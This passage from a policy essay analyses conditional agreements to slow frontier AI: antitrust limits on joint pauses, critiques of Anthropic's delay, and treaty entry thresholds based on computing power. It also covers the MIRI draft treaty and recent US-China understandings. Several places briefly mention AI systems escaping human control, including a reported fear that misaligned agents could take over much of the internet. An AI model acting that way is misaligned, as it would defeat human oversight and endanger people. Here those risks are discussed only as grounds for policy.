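The plan has two further difficulties. Researchers who hold shares in their employer would lose money if the stoppage worked, and those who pledged early might change their minds when the day came. Employers are also becoming less dependent on them. METR estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speedup at Anthropic came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a stoppage would probably have less effect each year that researchers waited for the threshold. (The 1,171 people who signed the July letter show that many employees will put their names to a common worry. Giving up a salary asks far more of them.)

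### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Felstead warns that a joint pause might count as one. The government can prosecute such agreements, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the damage.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The companies would do better to argue that their agreement sets a safety standard and restricts competition no more than necessary. A court might accept this argument for an agreement to use common tests, but would be less likely to accept it for an agreement only to stop development.

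Even a public offer can create antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call that Valassis would end a price war if its only rival responded in certain ways. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not agreed to anything, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. A conditional commitment takes the same form. An AI company that offered to slow down if a named rival did would have a better motive than Valassis, but its lawyers would notice the similarity. This may be one reason the companies' statements are so vague about who must join.

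Antitrust authorities are rightly suspicious of such agreements, because a commitment to act only when everyone else does can delay safety measures as easily as it can protect the companies that want them. In 1969 the US government accused the largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

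The companies have several ways round the problem.

- They can *ask for a law*. American courts protect joint lobbying, and companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. This is the remedy behind Amodei's five principles.
- The government can *sponsor the agreement*. The Defense Production Act lets the president's officials oversee voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would have to show that a slowdown served that purpose.
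- The companies can *ask in advance*. The Justice Department will say whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement, but its answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs or a later administration.
- Each company can *act separately*, as Anthropic did with its delay. Companies may follow a rival's example as long as they have not agreed to do so. They give up the assurance that an agreement would provide.

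Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor would partly reduce the antitrust risk, since each developer would contract only with the auditor. But courts can still find a conspiracy when rivals each sign with the same middleman knowing that the others will too. The researchers' pledge may be legally safer, because American antitrust law exempts much collective action by employees.

A Dutch case shows how the first remedy can work. In 2013 energy companies agreed, as part of a national plan, to close five old coal-fired power stations. The competition authority objected that the agreement was unlawful because consumers would pay more than the cleaner air was worth to them. The government then set minimum efficiency standards that the five stations could not meet, and all five had closed by 2017.

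### Cheap talk and regulatory capture

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's delay is cheap talk. Outsiders did not see the original date in November and will not see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already told investors in October, in its stock-market listing prospectus, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It kept releasing products on schedule. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

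Part of the charge is wrong. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The delay also lost it time in a close race. But investors cannot have thought the delay did Anthropic much harm, because the shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. The complaint about checking is stronger, but Anthropic could easily answer it by giving its embedded evaluators the planned date of each large training run and letting them publish whether the run started on time and which models were subject to the 14-day rule.

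Critics who accuse a company of regulatory capture mean that it wants rules to hold back its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to a post on Freedom Bunker, he has since argued that Amodei should not run the company if he really thinks its technology could wipe people out. The same post reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. It also quotes the founder of an AI start-up, who thinks that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

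Amodei responded to Sacks's first point in 2025 by noting that Anthropic had backed a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main duties. The waiting period would likewise apply to companies that advance the frontier, which few start-ups do. Amodei's answer to the second point is that if careful companies gave up, others would build the technology anyway. Some critics say that Anthropic is behind and wants its rivals to wait for it, which contradicts others who say that it is ahead and wants to lock in its position. A wait that applied equally to all the leading companies would do little for either aim, though it could help a company that had fallen a few weeks behind.

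The most serious version of the charge is that the outside evaluators are not independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that they belong to a network tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. It exaggerates in describing them all as controlled by Anthropic and its circle, since METR, for one, published the awkward finding that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed. But METR did that review at Anthropic's invitation, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. An evaluator that depends on the company for access can't easily insist on more. Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as his model, avoids this problem because the examiners work for a public agency and the bank can't turn them away. A law could do the same for AI by letting a public agency choose the evaluators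 and charging the companies for them.

The rest of Amodei's proposal is hard to explain as regulatory capture. Large companies that want protection from regulation usually ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and to be shielded from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they follow every rule.

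## Conditional agreements on AI between states

The law Amodei wants would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. How much that matters, and which other governments would have to join, depends on how the effects of each country's restraint combine. Researchers and officials disagree about this, so they favour different agreements.

### Does everyone have to stop?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than people would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. If so, restraint resembles a weakest-link good, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States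 paused alone, and that the next developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused but nobody else did.

| Countries that stop | Delay before anyone passes today's best systems |
|---|---|
| China only | None |
| Everyone except the United States and China | None |
| United States only | About 6 months |
| United States and China | About 2 years |
| Everyone | As long as the agreement holds |

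In the ten-country game, every country that acts adds 1 to everyone's benefit. Here a country's restraint adds nothing unless every country ahead of it has stopped too, so the leader's decision matters most. The table also shows that a partial agreement can buy time, which half a dike cannot do. (The delays could be longer than these estimates, since developers that are behind probably learn a good deal from those in front.)

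CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States led China by at least a year and maybe a year and a half. If he is right, the United States could stop alone for at least a year before China overtook it, twice as long as MIRI's researchers assume. A long lead makes it safer to slow down, but Trump mentioned the lead while explaining why he would not slow down.

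Others think that each slowdown lowers the risk somewhat. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. On this view, a six-month delay would be worthwhile, and no country would need to wait for all the others before slowing down. But countries would still contribute very unequally, because most frontier development takes place in two of them.

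A third view is that the leader's safety work matters most. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This view treats safety as a best-shot good, which needs only one capable party. It implies that an agreement would do harm if it slowed the leader while its rivals caught up.

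However, a safety method protects people only from the developers who use it. The leader could publish its method, but rivals may ignore it if it makes their models slower or more expensive. The leader would then need their agreement. Rather than seek agreement, it could use its lead to defend itself, which may work against cyberattacks but seems less promising against a system that nobody can control.

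| View of AI restraint | Who has to join | Suitable condition |
|---|---|---|
| One uncontrolled system endangers everyone | Every country able to build one | The United States and China first, then all the others |
| Each slowdown helps | The largest developers, as many as are willing | A low threshold, or none |
| The leader's safety work matters most | The leader | None, though the leader should share what it learns |

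All three views need the United States. They differ mainly over whether it should wait for China.

The answer may also change with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. Only a few companies can afford to train such a model now, but a great many organisations could by then. An agreement between two governments that might be nearly enough today could therefore fall far short in five years.

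### Counting members by computing power

A treaty could measure participation by how much of the world's AI computing power its members hold, much as the Kyoto Protocol used emissions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, April 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15 per cent. The list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and both countries have built a great deal since. For illustration, suppose that those shares still hold and that the European Union and the rest of the world have 5 per cent each.

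| The treaty requires | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? | Smallest group that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power | Yes | Yes | United States |
| 55% | No | Yes | United States |
| 80% | No | Yes | United States and the EU |
| 90% | No | No | United States and China |
| 60 states | Yes | Yes | Any 60 |

Any threshold above 25 per cent gives the United States a veto, and any above 85 per cent gives China one too. A 55 per cent threshold worked well in the Paris Agreement, but here the United States could meet it alone, so negotiators would have to add a minimum number of parties.

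A threshold based only on the number of countries has the opposite problem, because the 27 members of the European Union and 33 other countries could bring a treaty into force with at most a tenth of the world's computing power. Under MIRI's estimates, their restraint would not delay frontier AI development.

Negotiators who wanted both powers to join could name them. If that was too awkward, they could require the joining states to hold half of the computing power *outside* the country with the most. China has 15 of those 25 points, so the condition could not be met without it. The test ban's rule about reactors similarly covered the states that mattered without naming them.

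The shares will also change while governments are ratifying. If China's share rose to 30 per cent and America's fell to 60, China could block any treaty with a threshold above 70 per cent, rather than above 85. It would therefore gain a veto over a treaty with an 80 per cent threshold after governments had signed it. Fixing the shares on the day of signature avoids this, but could give a country more weight than its current share warrants, as happened with Russia under Kyoto.

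Governments would first have to agree on which country a data centre's computing power counts towards. American companies own large data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. A government would have reason to overstate its share if it wanted a veto, or to understate it if it had something to hide. Kyoto's negotiators could work from national emissions reports, but there is no comparable public record of AI chips.

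### What researchers have proposed

Researchers who propose AI treaties have given more thought to what should trigger restrictions than to what should bring the treaty into force. Most would base the trigger on the amount of computation used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A low threshold leaves a margin for error, but it covers far more developers, so the treaty needs the cooperation of more countries.

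Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a set amount of computation, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. "Conditional" here refers to the level of risk rather than the number of states that have joined.

The treaty would depend on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's own institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted another treaty, want developers to show that a model is safe, so any doubt would stop the work. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that officials will need to show that a model is dangerous, which would let work continue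 in cases of doubt. He suggests designing tests clear enough to justify a pause. A government would want to know which rule applied before it gave foreign auditors the power to halt its companies' work.

The auditors' nationality would also matter. Scholefield and colleagues list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network of these bodies could hardly order a pause in China without first admitting a Chinese institute.

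The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty on AI. It would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. An international agency would approve training runs and releases. The proposal sets no condition for the treaty to take effect. If the final text didn't either, the Vienna Convention's default rule would require every state that negotiated the treaty to consent to it first. If all 193 UN members negotiated it, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of consenting, the treaty would have a 14 per cent chance of taking effect.

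PauseAI also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, but says nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long if others do not pause. Universal membership makes more sense as PauseAI's final aim than as a condition for starting.

MIRI researchers have drafted a full agreement. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (a leading type in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would pass the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make permitted runs more dangerous.

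The draft relies on the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that can amend the agreement by consensus. It provides for a review conference three years after entry into force, but its articles on amendment, duration and withdrawal do not say how many ratifications are needed for it to enter into force. In practice, both the United States and China would have to ratify it.

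Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow these two. Members could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, or threaten them with sanctions. The draft goes much further than Montreal's trade limits. Article XII allows a member to sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort to stop anyone from building superintelligence, even in countries that never joined, so a country would gain no freedom by staying out.

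No other proposal penalizes refusal so severely. The threat would deter a small country if both Washington and Beijing were willing to act, but attacking a nuclear power such as Russia would risk the kind of catastrophe the agreement exists to prevent. The article also raises a legal problem, since a treaty cannot normally impose duties on a state that has not consented. Outsiders would reasonably ask why two governments should write and amend the rules for every state.

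The same council has to approve by consensus any inspection that a member demands at short notice. If it still consisted of only the United States and China, each could block inspections of its own sites indefinitely. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each gather its own intelligence on the other.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed milder incentives in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify whole countries whose domestic rules met agreed standards for civilian AI. Participating countries would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries and deny those countries specialised chips. A government could then join by changing its own laws, and would have a reason to do so even if it did not fear AI.

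As with any trade penalty, this would do little until large markets applied it. It would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can recognise a can of CFCs, but almost every product may soon be made with some help from AI, and AI services cross borders without passing through customs. Withholding chips is simpler and would put great pressure on a country that can't make its own. It would work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and less and less well against China as its own chip industry improves.

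### What governments have signed

Governments have made agreements on AI, but most are not legally binding, and the great powers have no AI treaty among themselves.

| Initiative | Who has agreed | Legal force | Limits on developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European and other states | Binding on parties once in force | None |
| Finland and Norway's call, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None | None, but it asks for mandatory tests |
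| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | None | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten states | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | None | None, but it covers military use |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided |

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the organisation. The five don't have to include any particular country, or any country that can train a frontier model.

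That low threshold suits the convention because citizens of a country that joins gain some protection even if no other country takes part. Parties must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to address the risks from private companies, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The same threshold would be much too low for a treaty that limited the training of frontier models.

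Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. In it, 22 leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

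The appeal does not specify those thresholds and is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at launch. Stubb told POLITICO that he wanted to build momentum and bring in Washington and Beijing later, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown, which makes the appeal easier to sign but also makes a country's signature weak evidence that it would accept a limit.

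The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November has almost the opposite membership. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Its text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), concerns the security of AI supply chains, and the signatories resolve to set up working groups. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

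The declaration does not call for its members to restrain their own AI development. But they include the main designer of AI chips and several important suppliers, so they have far more to offer or withhold than most of the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in both groups at the start. A certification scheme like Trager's would need the appeal's aims and the leverage of the declaration's members.

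China has objected to the second group. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the declaration, opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. (The "SI" in the title stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.)

The United States and China have dealt with each other separately. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the words of a White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In mid-November, VOA reported that the channel was not yet operating and that communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

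The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

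Even Bessent's account leaves the scope unclear. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave many smaller decisions to machines. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower but clearer, and the White House put it in writing. The word "involved" is also too broad, because it includes an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under pressure.

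Britain wants something broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
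- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The G20 has the members such an agreement needs, since the United States, China and the European Union hold about 95 per cent of the computing power in the example above. But it works by consensus, so any member can keep a guardrail out of the text, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. Britain could write a separate compact for willing governments to sign. It would then have to decide whether to start without the United States, which has already said it opposes global rules.

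Burnham said that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In September Amodei feared that a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, which is before the summit. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December, which would at least give governments a text to discuss.

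### From a narrow ban to a full pause

Amodei's third step is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". That wording allows for very different agreements between the United States and China. They can be ordered from those that require each side to give up little to those that would stop the AI race.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What the other side could check | Position by early December 2026 |
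|---|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents to each other | Some secrecy | Little, unless an unreported incident comes to light | Agreed, but not operating in mid-November |
| Ban major military action by AI without a human | Some speed in battle | Almost nothing | Oral understanding |
| Share ways of testing models | Some technical knowledge | The tests themselves | Under discussion |
| Limit how fast AI can improve AI | Part of a lead, or of a chance to catch up | Developers' records, if inspectors can see them | No agreement |
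| Pause training above a ceiling | The race itself | Chips and data centres, if inspectors can visit | Proposed by researchers |

The lower agreements can work without much trust. Each government wants to hear about a runaway system on the other side before it mistakes the effects for an attack, and has little to gain by hiding one of its own that might spread. A ban on autonomous attacks is more tempting to break, because the side whose machines decide faster may win a battle, but each government also has its own reasons for keeping control of its weapons.

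At the more demanding stages, each side would gain by cheating, so it needs proof that the other is complying. Stricter commitments are not always harder to verify, however. A limit on automated research restricts each country less than a pause, but it is harder to check. Governments might therefore find it easier to verify a strict ceiling on large training runs than a moderate limit on the pace of AI development.

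It is also doubtful that the lower agreements lead to the higher ones. Hotlines and promises about weapons need no inspectors, so neither government gets practice in admitting inspectors. Sharing tests is more useful preparation because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments, for much the same reason, to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

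### Washington, Beijing and the countries in between

Trump has rejected the more demanding half of these steps. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead doesn't open itself up to the others. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Part of his objection is sound, because inspectors could learn things in American data centres that would help China catch up. MIRI's researchers concede that their proposed agreement could expose sensitive information and would require the United States to give up its lead.

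Whether that lead is worth keeping depends on what happens at the end of the race. It is worth a great deal if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can, being a year ahead means reaching the disaster a year earlier. The administration's arguments mostly assume the first case, while MIRI's assume something close to the second. (Washington is also divided. After the summit Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development.)

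Xi sounds more willing. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But a country that is behind loses less from a common slowdown and may gain from it, so his statement is weak evidence of what China would accept. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be stronger evidence.

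Beijing also has objections. On the Monday before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. If Beijing believes Washington wants to hold China back, it will suspect that a treaty has the same purpose. Washington could offer better chips in return for verified restraint, but it is tightening restrictions instead. Such an offer also loses value as China's own chips improve. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they were already allowed to buy, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

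Even if both governments wanted a limit, they would disagree about its form. If each halved its computing power, the shares above would fall from 75 to 37.5 for the United States and from 15 to 7.5 for China, leaving the American advantage at five to one. A common ceiling on the size of any training run would remove much of that advantage. The United States would therefore prefer halving, and China would prefer the ceiling. The naval treaties between the world wars had the same problem, since they allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States until Japan refused to continue with them.

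Other governments may not want to wait while Washington and Beijing argue. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger but calls for the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks playing a central part in setting the standards. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a veto in the Assembly, so they couldn't stop the talks from starting, though they could ignore the result.

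The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines took effect after 40 ratifications, and well over 100 countries joined, though the United States, China and Russia did not. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own people, whatever others do. By contrast, a promise not to train a frontier model removes hardly any danger if it comes from a government with no frontier developers. Even the mine treaty lost a member that feared a country outside it when Finland left in January 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

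The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could still write a treaty in two parts, each with its own threshold. Duties to report incidents, share tests and train inspectors would begin after perhaps 20 ratifications. A ceiling on training would begin only when members held 90 per cent of the world's computing power, which on present shares means both the United States and China. Members would give up little while they waited, and the two powers would have a tested inspection system to join if an accident changed their minds. But the first part would give neither power a reason to join the second. To create one, the members would have to control something that both powers need. The Netherlands comes closest, because it is home to the only company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips.
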